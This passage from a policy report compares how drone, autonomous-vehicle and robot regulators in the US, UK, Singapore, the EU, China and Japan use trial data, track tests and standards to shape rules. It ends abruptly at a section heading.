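In 2024, before the FAA had finished learning from its trials, Congress gave the agency four months to propose a general rule for BVLOS flights and a further 16 months after the proposal to issue the final version. The FAA missed the September 2024 deadline for the proposal. In June 2025 an executive order gave it 30 days to propose the rule, and it published the proposal on 7 August.

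The proposed rule, Part 108, would allow routine flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight, up to 400 feet above the ground. *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025) notes that it would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds with their cargo, 24 times the 55-pound limit for small drones. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) describes the regulations as performance-based, meaning they specify what a drone or operator must achieve and leave more choice of equipment. The rule would also cover companies that provide traffic management for drones.

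Under certain conditions, the proposal would require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically to give way to a drone. There would be exceptions near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA reopened public comments in January 2026 specifically on right of way and electronic broadcasting. GAO later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid each other.

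BEYOND was poorly placed to settle this question because it recorded very few flights in which a drone had to detect a non-broadcasting aircraft without human help. Such flights would provide the best evidence of how reliably drones can do this, which pilots who object to giving way to them will want to know. More of these flights would have given both sides better evidence, but they might not have ended the dispute, which is also about who should pay for new equipment.

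The White House office that reviews regulations received the final rule on 10 July 2026. It was still reviewing the rule on 3 December, four days before the FAA's legal deadline.

While that review was under way, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Major Expansion of FAA BEYOND* (2026) credited BEYOND with "critical real-world operational and safety data" that had informed the rule. This account and the Inspector General's could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Officials who had spent years reviewing waivers would have known which safety measures operators could manage and where applications stalled, and could have used that experience to draft the rule without analysing the flight data systematically. The FAA may also have improved its analysis after the audit, although the proposal came out only five weeks later.

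The department's claim is hard to test because its announcement does not identify any provision that BEYOND's data changed, such as a required distance between aircraft that the FAA set after studying a particular set of flights. Without such an example, the safest conclusion is that the programme gave the FAA useful experience and that the effect of its data on the rule is unknown.

The same announcement opened BEYOND's second phase to as many as eight more lead participants, which would double its size. The second phase covers flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*). Once a general rule allows ordinary BVLOS flights without a waiver, the FAA will have to offer permission for harder flights if it wants to keep trading permission for data. It will also lose data on the ordinary flights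 unless the rule requires operators to report them.

### The British sandbox

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) gave the job of gathering trial data to a dedicated Test and Evaluation team. The CAA's *Test & Evaluation Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) describes two main sources of flights. One is the beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) sandbox, which has projects with Amazon, Wing, Matternet, the inspection company Airspection, the National Police Air Service and the Snowdonia Aerospace Centre. The other is a group of 11 operators that fly in what the CAA calls atypical air environments, where crewed aircraft are unlikely to be, such as the air close to a railway line or a wind turbine.

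The team handles data in five stages:

1. **Data request.** A policy team in the CAA explains what it needs to find out, such as how accurately drones report their position.
2. **Data collection plan.** The test team works out which operators can supply that information and in what format, and tells them how the CAA will use it.
3. **Data collection.** The operators fly and send in their data.
4. **Data analysis.** The test team cleans and anonymises the data, then looks for an answer.
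5. **Data reporting.** The policy team receives the results, and the two teams discuss what they mean for the policy.

The CAA settles many of its questions before the data arrive. It is writing policies on several technical subjects, including the radio link between pilot and drone, collision avoidance, and the signals that make aircraft visible to one another. The test team and the policy teams agreed initial testing requirements for each subject before the CAA published the first versions of the policies. The CAA therefore need not ask every operator for everything. An operator flying near an offshore wind farm, for example, might have useful data on how many aircraft use that airspace but little on how radio links perform in a city.

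The resulting data can be detailed. For one operator, the team compared the position the drone reported with the position broadcast by a separate satellite navigation device on board. Over a month of flights, the two differed by an average of about 10 metres horizontally and 6 feet vertically. A collision-avoidance policy has to allow for such errors, because another aircraft has only an estimate of the drone's position to steer by.

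The test team does not oversee operators' flights, and it makes a point of telling them so. This should make companies more willing to share unflattering results, but testing and oversight are not fully separate. The same team helps operators get their authorisations, and a CAA safety panel uses data from flights in atypical environments to monitor whether they are safe. Operators in those environments could reasonably assume that poor results might reach someone with the power to act on them.

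From October 2024 to March 2026, the team received data on 1,672 flights totalling just over 350 hours. The sandbox accounted for 1,097 of these flights and more than 150 gigabytes of data. The flights in atypical environments produced less data but a clearer safety record. In more than 450 flights over 12 months, a drone left its planned route once, and other aircraft entered the surrounding area that operators monitor eight times. No drone left its permitted airspace, and no crewed aircraft entered it.

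The CAA does not say in its annual report how much the team costs or who funds it. The team leader's duties include aligning its work with the aims of the Department for Transport, so the government has some influence over the team whoever funds it. Operators such as Amazon and Wing have commercial reasons to fly, and the CAA does not mention paying them for data.

### Two British policies and what changed them

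The CAA says it has already used flight data to change one policy. In November 2025, it expanded CAP 3040, its policy for atypical air environments, with more guidance on railways, wind farms and how to define the airspace a drone may use. That was 13 months after the team began collecting data. The change was modest because it mainly helped operators apply an existing policy.

The other policy, CAP 3145, covers test sites. Normally each operator has to assess the ground and air risks wherever it wants to fly. Under CAP 3145, the CAA assesses a site once, and any operator that tests there can use the assessment in its own application. The CAA has approved four sites so far, at Predannack, Llanbedr, Westcott and Portland. They are limited to lower-risk flights, with restrictions on drone size and speed.

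The CAA published CAP 3145 in July 2025 and revised it four months later, at operators' request, to let drones drop articles at the sites. The CAA does not describe flight data as playing any part in the change, and the team has yet to carry out its plan to collect data from flights at the approved sites. The revision is therefore good evidence that the CAA listens to industry and can revise a document quickly, but it is not an example of data changing policy.

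The large sandbox dataset has not led to a published policy change either. The team has built software to process the data and has begun studying navigation errors, but says most of the policy benefits are still to come. The only policy the CAA says it changed because of its data was based on simple monthly statistics from the flights in atypical environments. This complicates the criticism of the FAA's monthly totals, because such totals can be enough to show that drones are staying where they should, even though they are a poor way to find out why a radio link failed.

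### Why the CAA could use its data sooner

The CAA's main advantage was that it linked each request for data to a policy under development and arranged in advance for the results to go back to the team writing it. Its team reports the statistics from atypical environments every month to senior managers and to the officials responsible for the policy, who can compare them with what the policy assumes. The Inspector General found that the FAA's data were spread across several offices and that participants did not know how the agency was using them. The difference is one of degree, since the FAA had consulted its rule-writers about what to collect.

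The difference in scale between the British and American programmes explains less about their record-keeping than it seems to. BEYOND's first phase had 70,563 flights, more than 40 times the British programme's 1,672, and it is easier to keep good records of fewer flights. But the FAA does not handle each flight separately. In its filing, it expects monthly reports from only about 15 operators, or 180 reports a year, while the CAA deals with 17 sandbox projects and operators in atypical environments. The FAA's workload was heavier before it closed a second partnership programme and cut its data forms and other collections from 25 to 6, according to the same filing. Even so, one office should be able to follow 15 operators closely.

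The difference in legal force is a better objection. A British policy concept describes how the CAA will judge a certain kind of flight, and the operator must still apply for its own authorisation. The CAA can revise such a document in four months. Part 108 would be federal law and would remove the need for most case-by-case waivers. The FAA therefore has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and send the final text to the White House, and a mistake would be harder to correct.

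The FAA's internal policies are a fairer comparison for the CAA's revisions. The FAA adopted its policy on assessing drone risks in October 2019, about 17 months after it chose the participants in the pilot programme. The CAA took 13 months, so the two regulators were almost equally quick by this measure. But the FAA drew mainly on its experience of reviewing applications, while the CAA says it used flight data. The CAA has not yet tried to turn trial results into a general rule that replaces individual permissions, which is the step that has taken the FAA longest.

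The evidence about the two programmes also differs in quality. An outside auditor checked BEYOND's records against those of the operators and found errors, while the British figures come from the team that runs the programme. The FAA's own report on its pilot programme was favourable too, but nine months later the Inspector General described planning and coordination problems that the report had barely mentioned. An audit of the CAA's team might likewise find faults that its annual report leaves out.

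Even with the questions agreed in advance, the CAA expects that its existing projects may not supply all the data it needs, and it plans to ask industry to help fill the gaps. But Amazon will fly where it expects to have customers. If the CAA needs to know how a drone's radar performs in heavy rain over an empty moor, it may have to find an operator with a reason to fly there or pay for the flights itself.

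## Vehicle tests required before driving on public roads

Drone operators gave regulators flight data because they wanted permission they could not get under the ordinary rules. Regulators of self-driving vehicles can apply the same pressure earlier, by keeping a vehicle off public roads until it has passed a test. Singapore does this, and the European Union, China and the United Kingdom have their own versions, but the United States has no federal equivalent. Singapore's record is especially useful because it has had a test track since 2017 and opened passenger services with tested vehicles in 2026. Some of those vehicles then had problems on the road that show how little a track test covers.

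### Singapore's tests and their legal basis

The Land Transport Authority (LTA), which regulates Singapore's roads and public transport, has supported trials of self-driving vehicles since 2015. In August 2016, it helped launch the Centre of Excellence for Testing and Research of Autonomous Vehicles (CETRAN) at Nanyang Technological University. According to MDDI's *Launch of CETRAN and Test Circuit at CleanTech Park* (2016), a government press release, the centre's job was to develop test requirements, because no international standard existed.

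The university, LTA and JTC (a state developer of industrial estates) developed the centre's two-hectare track, according to MDDI's *NTU, LTA and JTC Unveil Singapore’s First Autonomous Vehicle Test Centre* (2017). None of the three makes vehicles. The track reproduces common Singaporean road layouts and traffic rules. LTA's guide for applicants, *Autonomous Vehicles*, does not specify who pays for each assessment.

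CETRAN's Niels de Boer says the centre tests vehicles on LTA's behalf. LTA, not CETRAN, decides whether to authorise them, under the Road Traffic Act 1961 and the 2017 rules for autonomous vehicles made under that Act. The Ministry of Transport's *Oral Reply by Senior Minister of State for Transport Ms Sun Xueling* (2025) informed Parliament that every vehicle must pass a safety assessment before LTA authorises it for public roads. A company must therefore pass at CETRAN to get a permit, and it cannot lawfully start its trial without one.

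The permit also defines the area in which the vehicle may drive, and can restrict the hours and weather in which it drives and require a safety driver on board, according to an interview with CETRAN in the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International. The company must carry insurance for injury and damage to others, and the vehicle must have a data recorder that investigators can use after an accident.

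This is a regulatory sandbox, and de Boer compares its structure to Singapore's sandboxes for financial technology. The government could extend it after five years, before passing more permanent legislation, and is still using it nine years after making the rules. The Ministry of Transport's *Strengthening Safety and Handover Protocols for Deployment of Self-Driving Shuttle Buses* (2026) says that officials are considering a dedicated law as part of a review of liability and insurance.

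### What each stage tests

LTA's guide describes two routes, one of which is for "deployable" vehicles. Their model must already have a strong record of similar work, involving several vehicles over at least a year. These vehicles go through five stages before they can operate without a person on board.

| Stage | What the assessors examine |
|---|---|
| Milestone 1 (M1) | Basic manoeuvres on the closed track |
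| Demonstration | A run at the intended site, for the organisations concerned |
| Document review | The applicant's procedures for managing the service |
| Remote operations assessment | The equipment and procedures for controlling a vehicle from a distance |
| Deployment Readiness Assessment | Driving on the approved route over a period of time, with an operator on board to intervene |

The other route is for vehicles still in development. They must also pass M1. To drive in heavy traffic or at complicated junctions, they must then pass Milestone 2 (M2), which combines a document review, simulation, advanced manoeuvres on the track and a road test. An operator stays on board throughout. A vehicle can move to the first route once it has passed M2, has had a good record for a fixed period and has a realistic use.

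A vehicle with a proven record therefore faces an easier track test than an experimental one. It can skip M2 and its advanced manoeuvres, and LTA relies instead on the vehicle's past performance and long observation on the actual route. This is reasonable if the earlier work was similar enough, but the guide does not require the record to come from Singapore. ComfortDelGro's *Behind Autonomous Vehicle Familiarisation* (2026), a transport company's account of its preparations, points out that developers usually tune a system for the roads where they first deploy it. A system brought to Singapore then has to adapt to different junctions, traffic patterns and driving habits.

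LTA once planned to rely more on milestone tests. By 31 March 2022, only one vehicle had passed M2 and LTA was still developing a third milestone, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Update on LTA's Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). The member of Parliament who asked the question described the third milestone as allowing trials with or without a safety operator. LTA's current guide does not include that milestone, and the last step before driverless service is now the Deployment Readiness Assessment.

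In May 2026 another member asked what specific, quantifiable standards a vehicle had to meet in that assessment. The Ministry of Transport's reply, *LTA's Quantifiable Safety Metrics and AV Standards Governing AI Decision-Making* (2026), confirmed that there were both technical and public acceptance metrics. A vehicle must cover "sufficient distance" on its route without the safety operator having to intervene, and must handle the traffic situations that arise there. The minister gave no figures, so an outsider cannot tell whether a sufficient distance is 500 kilometres or 50,000. The result binds the company, but the public can learn little from it about how safe the vehicle has proved to be.

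### The passenger services in Punggol

In September 2025 Singapore's government was preparing three pilot shuttle routes in Punggol, a residential town in the north-east. By then Singapore had conducted 104 evaluations and had 19 self-driving vehicles deployed, according to *LTA reveals how AVs are tested before hitting Singaporean roads*, an article from AfMA, an Australasian fleet managers' association. A pass rate cannot be calculated from these figures, because one vehicle may need several evaluations.

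ComfortDelGro's first batch of shuttles passed M1 in late 2025, and LTA then approved road trials (TechNode Global). The shuttles first drove without passengers so engineers could adjust them to local roads and safety operators could learn how they behaved. Invited passengers began riding in April 2026. *ComfortDelGro begins free autonomous shuttle rides in Punggol* (Wong, 2026) reports that the company opened free rides to everyone on 22 June. Grab, a ride-hailing company working with the self-driving developer WeRide, had opened its shuttles to the public on 1 April.

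By then, one of ComfortDelGro's vehicles had already been in a collision, during road tests on 17 January. The vehicle detected an object that was not there and began to change lanes. The safety officer saw no obvious reason for the lane change and took over, and the vehicle hit a road divider. Nobody was hurt. LTA reviewed the incident with the company and ran a simulation, which indicated that the vehicle would probably have completed the manoeuvre safely if the officer had not intervened (LTA, 2026).

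A track test of basic manoeuvres is unlikely to catch either problem. The vehicle changed lanes competently but for a false reason, and the officer reacted sensibly to what looked like a fault. Before authorising a vehicle, LTA and CETRAN do check the operator's plans for when a person should take over, so ComfortDelGro's plan presumably passed a review. But reviewers cannot tell from a written plan how quickly a person will understand why the vehicle is turning.

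The more alarming event came on 5 November, when a Grab vehicle nearly hit a girl at a crossing. The vehicle was turning left on a green light while the pedestrians also had a green light, according to Chen (2026) in *AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl*. According to LTA's preliminary data, the vehicle had detected and was tracking the girl and the woman with her, who had been standing still. When the girl stepped out, the vehicle braked and steered away, then the safety operator took over and did the same, and the vehicle passed in front of her.

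As early as 2018, a vehicle had to show that it could "stop safely upon the detection of an obstacle" (LTA, *Autonomous vehicles must pass safety test before being allowed in trial areas*, 2018). The Punggol vehicle's sensors apparently worked, but it is harder to decide whether it should have waited for two people who had the right to cross but had not started. A test with a simple obstacle does not cover that decision. LTA said it would review whether the vehicle's response to such situations needed adjusting, and ordered Grab to stop testing at similar junctions in the meantime.

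LTA published its first quarterly figures on 4 December. Xinhua's *Singapore's autonomous vehicles travel 189,300 km in first 9 months of 2026* (2026) reports that 30 vehicles, 24 of them carrying passengers, covered 189,300 km in that period with no injuries. LTA listed seven incidents between July and early December and found the self-driving vehicle not at fault in two. The authorities considered that traffic rules had been broken in two of the seven, according to Lim (2026), in *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report*.

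The distance figure covers January to September, but the list of incidents starts in July, so it leaves out the January collision. *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026* (Wong, 2026) reports "zero accidents" for the nine months, which seems inconsistent with a vehicle hitting a divider. A fairer calculation uses only the third quarter, when the fleet drove 98,700 kilometres, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *陆交局发首份自驾车季度报告 今年来七起事故未造成人员伤亡* (2026), and had three incidents, or about one for every 33,000 kilometres. The four incidents since then may mean that the rate has risen, or that the vehicles are driving more and on harder routes.

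### What European type approval examines

Singapore authorises particular vehicles for a particular area, whereas the European Union approves the design of the driving system, under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022. The regulation covers vehicles that need no driver while they carry people or goods within a defined area, travel between fixed points, or park themselves in a suitable car park. It originally applied only to small series, which for passenger cars means at most 1,500 of each type a year.

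Auditors first examine the manufacturer's safety management system, the procedures its staff use to identify hazards, check software changes and respond to problems on the road. A manufacturer whose prototype drives well can still fail this part of the assessment if, for instance, nobody is responsible for following up reports of near misses.

To get European approval, the maker must also give the authority documents that explain the system's design, the conditions it can handle and what it does when something breaks. The maker may keep more sensitive analysis on its own premises to protect its secrets, but must let inspectors read it there. At the American drone test sites, by contrast, confidentiality often kept customers' data from the FAA.

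Simulation lets a maker try far more situations than it could stage on a track, but the authority has to decide whether to trust the results. Suppose the maker of the small delivery van simulates a million cases of a child running into the road, at different speeds and angles. The assessors can pick 20 of them and repeat them with a real van and a dummy. If the simulated van stops in 8 metres and the real one needs 11, the other 999,980 results are of little use until the maker corrects the model. Under the regulation, this check is part of a "credibility assessment", which also covers how the maker built and maintains its simulation tools.

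Physical tests follow on a track and on the road. Testers stage dangerous events on the track, such as a pedestrian stepping out or another car cutting in. Road tests show how the system handles ordinary, unscripted traffic. After approval, the manufacturer must report safety-critical events and send the authority regular reports on how the vehicles are performing.

The regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative safety target. Because no approval test could run long enough to confirm such a rate, much of the assessment covers the manufacturer's procedures, simulations and reports on vehicles in use. Approval does not entitle a company to start a robotaxi service, because member states still decide where and how driverless vehicles may operate.

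The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules prepared a broader regulation on automated driving, with a vote planned for June 2026. The draft combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, tests, and monitoring of vehicles in service. It has two versions because countries enforce vehicle rules differently. One is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. The other sets technical requirements that countries can write into their own law, which suits those where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

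### Chinese permits and the British authorisation scheme

China's system resembles Singapore's but spreads the work among many cities. Under trial rules that three national ministries issued in 2021, a company must test its vehicle in a closed area and have a recognised third-party testing body check its self-driving functions before applying to local authorities for a road permit. Before carrying passengers or goods in a pilot service, the vehicle must drive at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres on the roads concerned without breaking traffic law or causing an accident.

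A published threshold is better than "sufficient distance", but this one is low. At the incident rate Singapore recorded in its third quarter, about 97 in 100 vehicles would cover 1,000 kilometres without an incident. The threshold would exclude vehicles that drive badly every day, but not those with rare, serious faults.

Local control lets a city set conditions that suit its own streets, but it makes rules less consistent between cities. Asia News Network's *Tough questions lie ahead as Singapore accelerates push for driverless vehicles* says that China lacks clear national regulations and leaves the policing largely to cities. It adds that regulators have not settled how many vehicles one remote operator may supervise, even in Guangzhou, where companies already operate that way. A track test cannot determine that limit, because the limit depends on how often several vehicles need help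 at once.

In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the transport secretary to authorise a vehicle only if it passes the "self-driving test". This is a legal standard rather than a track test, and it requires that the vehicle be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. The government's safety principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the amount of track testing to the detailed regulations.

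The Act's rules on information are stronger. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and it can commit an offence by giving false safety information or withholding information it should have disclosed. These rules address a weakness in any test, since the maker knows far more than the examiner about where the system fails. The government planned to offer permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Ordinary British trials with a safety driver do not need authorisation under the Act.

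### The United States and AV STEP

Under self-certification, an American manufacturer can sell or deploy a self-driving vehicle without passing any federal test of its driving. Existing safety standards cover features such as brakes and crash protection. States can require their own permits, as California does.

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a federal programme called AV STEP that would have moved its approach closer to the European model. Companies would have submitted information about their safety processes, including an independent assessment, and accepted reporting duties and conditions on their operations. Joining would have been voluntary, so a company could have deployed a vehicle that met federal safety standards without taking part. The main incentive NHTSA proposed was a new path to exemptions for vehicles that did not meet those standards.

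The proposal appeared five days before a change of administration. The new administration's framework, announced in April 2025, focused on making exemptions easier to get and simplifying crash reports, neither of which requires a test before deployment. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require developers to have a safety case, but it would not give NHTSA a minimum standard to enforce before a vehicle reaches the road.

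### The case for mandatory tests

The near miss in Punggol is good evidence for requiring permission. LTA learned of it the same day, had data from the vehicle by the next day, and told Grab to stop testing at such junctions before anyone had established a fault. It could do this because Grab needed permission to be on the road. According to Lianhe Zaobao, LTA said in November that it could suspend or revoke an operator's permission if necessary. American regulators can investigate a defect and press for a recall, but a federal agency cannot withdraw permission that it did not give.

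This supports the permit more than the track test, because LTA could issue permits based on documents alone and still order a pause. The track test serves to keep the worst vehicles away from the public, and a count of failures, with the faults CETRAN found, would show how well it does so. The absence of injuries in 189,300 kilometres is weaker evidence, because safety operators were there to intervene, as one did in November.

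Mandatory testing also gives companies a reason to cooperate. A company that withheld its documents from LTA would not be allowed on public roads, whereas the ten American proving grounds could withhold their data without consequence.

### Delay, ageing and false assurance

Opponents of mandatory tests worry first about delay. Almost ten years passed between the launch of CETRAN and the first public rides in Punggol, and in 2022 Singapore had not finished writing the test intended to qualify vehicles for driverless trials. A company ready for that test would have had to wait for the state, but there may have been no such company. Only one vehicle had passed even M2, which suggests that the technology was at least as far behind as the test.

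Delay also matters less if the vehicles are no safer than human drivers. Asia News Network concludes that definitive proof that they are safer is still a long way off. If they turn out to be much safer, each year of delay will have led to avoidable deaths, but a regulator cannot know this without allowing some vehicles onto the road. Singapore therefore admits them in small numbers with an operator on board.

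Singapore's requirement for a year's record raises a different problem, because a city can safely ask for experience gained elsewhere only if another city has been willing to go first. Singapore also has a route for vehicles without such a record, but it is slower, so an operator in a hurry will prefer a system that has already gained its experience in another city.

Tests can also fall behind the technology. Singapore last revised Technical Reference 68, its technical guidelines for self-driving vehicles, in 2021. According to LTA, that revision added guidance on using machine learning safely, but driving software has changed a great deal since then. The government was still reviewing the document in May 2026, when passenger services were already running. The damage is limited because the guidelines do not authorise vehicles, and LTA can add a condition to a permit without waiting for a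 new edition, as its order to Grab showed.

The most serious objection to such tests is that they may give false assurance, and Singapore offers some evidence for this. In September 2025 the government told Parliament that a vehicle must be able to "respond safely to the behaviour of other road users" before it could operate. A parent in Punggol might reasonably have taken this to mean that someone had checked what the shuttle would do if a child stepped off the kerb. CNA's *Punggol residents concerned about AV safety after two near misses* (2026) reported that parents of young children were particularly worried after a near miss, though residents were open to the trials continuing.

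LTA's survey results are much more positive. Of the 2,330 passengers it surveyed in the third quarter, 98% felt safe. But these passengers had chosen to ride, answered before the November near misses, and were sitting inside the vehicle. The public acceptance metrics in the readiness assessment would be more informative if they included pedestrians who cross the road in front of the vehicle.

Grab also plans to increase its fleet from 10 vehicles to 50, according to CNA's *Grab to expand autonomous vehicle fleet from 10 to 50* (2026), and to offer on-demand rides at commercial fares, according to CNA's *Grab to pilot on-demand autonomous vehicle service in Punggol* (2026). Each new pick-up point can add junctions that the shuttles did not use before, and the vehicle in the November near miss was testing a new route for this on-demand service. LTA will therefore have to decide how much of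 the evidence from the old routes applies to the new ones.

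## Robotics test centres and the standards they produced

Makers of robots for homes, hospitals and emergency crews started without agreed tests, as Singapore's test centre had, but they did not have to satisfy a permit system. Public laboratories in Japan and the United States built test equipment for these robots and then turned their procedures into published standards. The standards were voluntary, but gained force when certifiers, large buyers or lawmakers began to rely on them.

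### From hazards to test rigs in Tsukuba

In 2009 several Japanese companies had care robots close to sale. According to project slides (2014) from NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial technology, there was still no international safety standard for such robots, no laboratory set up to test them and no body to certify them. NEDO commissioned a five-year project to create all three.

Public institutes and manufacturers worked together on the project. The testing group included the national research institute AIST, the Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI), Nagoya University and the Japan Quality Assurance Organization (JQA), which certifies products. The companies developing robots included Panasonic, Toyota, Honda and Cyberdyne, which makes powered suits. The testing group equipped the Robot Safety Center in Tsukuba, north-east of Tokyo, so that a company could get all the necessary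 tests done at one site.

The project cost ¥7.4 billion, including work on the companies' robots. NEDO's final evaluation (2014) objects that its reviewers had only the total and could not judge how NEDO had divided it. In 2012 a government spending review had told NEDO to favour the test methods, which had more public value, and to let companies pay for solving problems specific to their own products.

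The engineers first had to decide what to test. JARI's *Personal care robot* explains that designers usually identify risks from records of past defects, and very few records existed for such new machines. The project borrowed knowledge from the car and electrical industries and gave developers a worksheet for scoring each hazard. Its example for a powered wheelchair uses this formula:

risk = severity × (frequency + probability + difficulty of avoidance)

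If electromagnetic interference makes the wheelchair hit somebody, the collision scores 4 for severity, 2 for frequency, 2 for probability and 3 for difficulty of avoidance on the worksheet, so the risk is 4 × (2 + 2 + 3) = 28. If a control system fault causes the same collision, the frequency score is 3 and the risk is 4 × (3 + 2 + 3) = 32, so the fault is the more urgent problem.

The main hazards then needed tests. A later guide to the centre, JARI (2020), matches its equipment to the dangers roughly as follows:

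| Hazard | Test |
|---|---|
| Electromagnetic interference causes a malfunction | Operation in a shielded chamber |
| Heat, damp or vibration disables a safety system | A chamber that combines all three |
| The robot tips over | Static stability tests, and driving on flat and sloping tracks |
| Safety parts fail with use | Long runs on a rotating drum |
| The robot does not notice an obstacle | Obstacle detection tests |
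| The robot hits or squeezes a person | Collision tests with dummies |

A standard test also needs fixed conditions. ISO (2020), a technical report on test methods for these robots, specifies a room temperature of 10 to 30 °C, a fully charged robot and a floor with a certain amount of grip. It also notes that testers may have to disable part of the robot. In a collision test, for example, they disconnect the obstacle sensor, because otherwise the robot might stop before it hit anything.

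### How the work became ISO 13482

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, whose experts draft standards in committees. A text normally goes through a committee draft, a draft standard and a final draft, and members can demand changes along the way. The standard for personal care robots had to go through the draft standard stage twice before ISO published it as ISO 13482 on 1 February 2014.

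Japanese sources give the project most of the credit for the standard. According to AIST slides published by Japan's Cabinet Office, the consortium submitted the draft and led the discussion. The citation for a Prime Minister's award to the project's leaders adds that they used results from the centre to counter European proposals. Both accounts come from the project or its supporters. JARI claims less, saying that it belonged to the working group that drafted the standard and tried to have the Japanese results reflected there. Still, Japan's delegates probably had unusual influence because they could bring measurements. Even in 2020, ISO reported a worldwide lack of facilities able to conduct such tests.

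ISO 13482 requires the maker to assess a robot's risks, deal with hazards such as heat and vibration, and verify that safety functions such as emergency stops work. It covers robots that move around and do tasks, robots that people wear and robots that people ride. It excludes medical, industrial and military robots, as well as any that fly, work under water or travel at 20 km/h or more.

To certify a robot, JQA first examines how the company manages its design work and whether the design meets the standard. It then checks quality control at the factory and has the product tested. If JQA grants a licence, it continues to monitor the company, according to a second presentation published by the Cabinet Office.

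JQA issued its first certificate in February 2013, for Cyberdyne's powered suit HAL. The standard would not be final for another year, so JQA had to certify the suit against the draft. Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed with a section that detaches to become a wheelchair, and a warehouse safety system from Daifuku received certificates on 17 February 2014, 16 days after ISO published the standard. AIST's *Project for developing and evaluating efficacy and safety standards*, from about 2015, reported that seven robots had been certified and that four companies were selling theirs. By September 2020, 17 products had been certified.

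That is modest growth for a standard meant to open a market. The award citation says sales grew after certification, but it does not compare certified robots with uncertified ones, and sales of new products often grow anyway. NEDO's reviewers had warned in 2014 that proof of safety would not be enough to make people buy robots.

### The missing numbers

Engineers who took a combined bed and wheelchair through certification complained that ISO 13482 was a conceptual standard without concrete values, which made it hard to work out how to design and evaluate a robot to meet it. NEDO's reviewers also noted that it contained only general requirements. For example, a company building a robot to fetch drinks in a care home would know that it must reduce the risk from collisions, but would still have to decide how hard the robot may bump into a frail 85-year-old.

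The generality was partly deliberate. In NEDO's mid-term evaluation (2011), outside reviewers argued that robots, users and settings varied too much for an ever-growing list of detailed criteria to be useful. They asked for a framework that ordinary people could trust, and NEDO said it had worked towards one. This was a reasonable choice, because a limit suitable for a walking aid might be meaningless for a warehouse vehicle. But it left much of the difficult work to the companies, and that work was harder for those with less experience.

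ISO's 2020 report on test methods describes dozens of tests and gives pass or fail criteria for some of them, including noise and surface temperature. However, the manufacturer uses its own risk assessment to decide which tests are necessary and which settings to use. ISO also warned that the methods had not been widely tried. Laboratories normally check a new method by testing the same item at several sites and comparing the results, but there were too few suitable sites to do this formally.

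The Japanese state then paid for more detailed guidance. From October 2021 to March 2025, AIST led a project to develop safety guidelines with numerical criteria for three groups of care robots: lifting aids that a carer wears, other lifting aids, and outdoor walking aids. The guidelines were due in March 2025, 11 years after the standard they were meant to clarify, and drafts would then go to standards bodies, according to a project summary from AMED (2024), Japan's medical research agency. AMED's project report (2025) explains that developers new to the field struggle to choose safety measures from a risk assessment of their own product.

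NEDO's reviewers doubted that the centre's testing could pay for itself, because the market was small and companies did not have to get a certificate or use the centre. They suggested that it also test components and foreign products. JARI later acquired the centre, and JARI's *Robot Safety Center* now advertises electrical safety testing, help with certification and remote tests, in which a company posts its product to Tsukuba and watches by video. This wider range of services gives the centre other customers when few care robots are ready for testing.

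### NIST's tests for emergency robots

The American tests began with the needs of bomb squads and rescue teams, which had bought robots, found them hard to use effectively, and could not tell from advertisements which new ones were better. In 2005 the Department of Homeland Security began a partnership with NIST to develop comparable tests. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* lists the department as the main sponsor, with support from the Justice Department and several military bodies. The money therefore came mostly from agencies that use such robots or equip the people who do.

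*Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots*, by Messina, Huang and colleagues, describes three parts of a test method: an apparatus, a procedure and a way to measure performance. The method does not restrict the robot's design, so a robot may climb stairs on wheels, tracks or legs, as long as it reaches the top.

One test apparatus is a staircase that testers can set as steep as 45 degrees. They can fit steel treads and wet them, and they place the side walls 0.6, 1.2 or 2.4 metres apart to imitate the inside of a bus, a public building or an open area. A safety rope holds the robot if it falls. The operator sits out of sight and hearing of the stairs and relies on the robot's cameras and controls, as a bomb technician would. The manufacturer supplies an expert operator, so the result represents the robot at its best.

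The robot repeats the climb 10 to 30 times. To pass, it can have no faults in 10 attempts, no more than one in 20 or no more than three in 30, a rule that Jacoff, Virts and Saidi describe as roughly 80% reliability with 80% confidence. Messina and colleagues illustrate the rule with a fictional test form, in which the robot loses a track on the 7th climb, turns over on the 13th and drops its camera on the 28th. It completes the other 27 climbs and meets the standard, though a police officer reading the form might still want a sturdier robot.

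The form is more useful than the verdict alone. Testers use it to record the result of every attempt, the time of each fault, the lighting, the radio settings and the robot's exact configuration. A separate form covers each repair, including the tools used and the time taken. Four synchronised video feeds show the robot, the operator's hands and the screen. If the maker changes the configuration, for instance by adding an arm, testers should repeat all the tests, because the extra weight may make the robot worse on stairs.

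For each test method, emergency responders describe what they need a robot to do, and NIST builds a prototype apparatus and tries it out in robot competitions and training exercises. A committee of ASTM International, a private standards organisation, then votes on the method. Robot developers, emergency responders and test administrators have equal representation on the committee. According to Jacoff and colleagues, the committee has adopted 15 of more than 50 methods.

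### How buyers used the results

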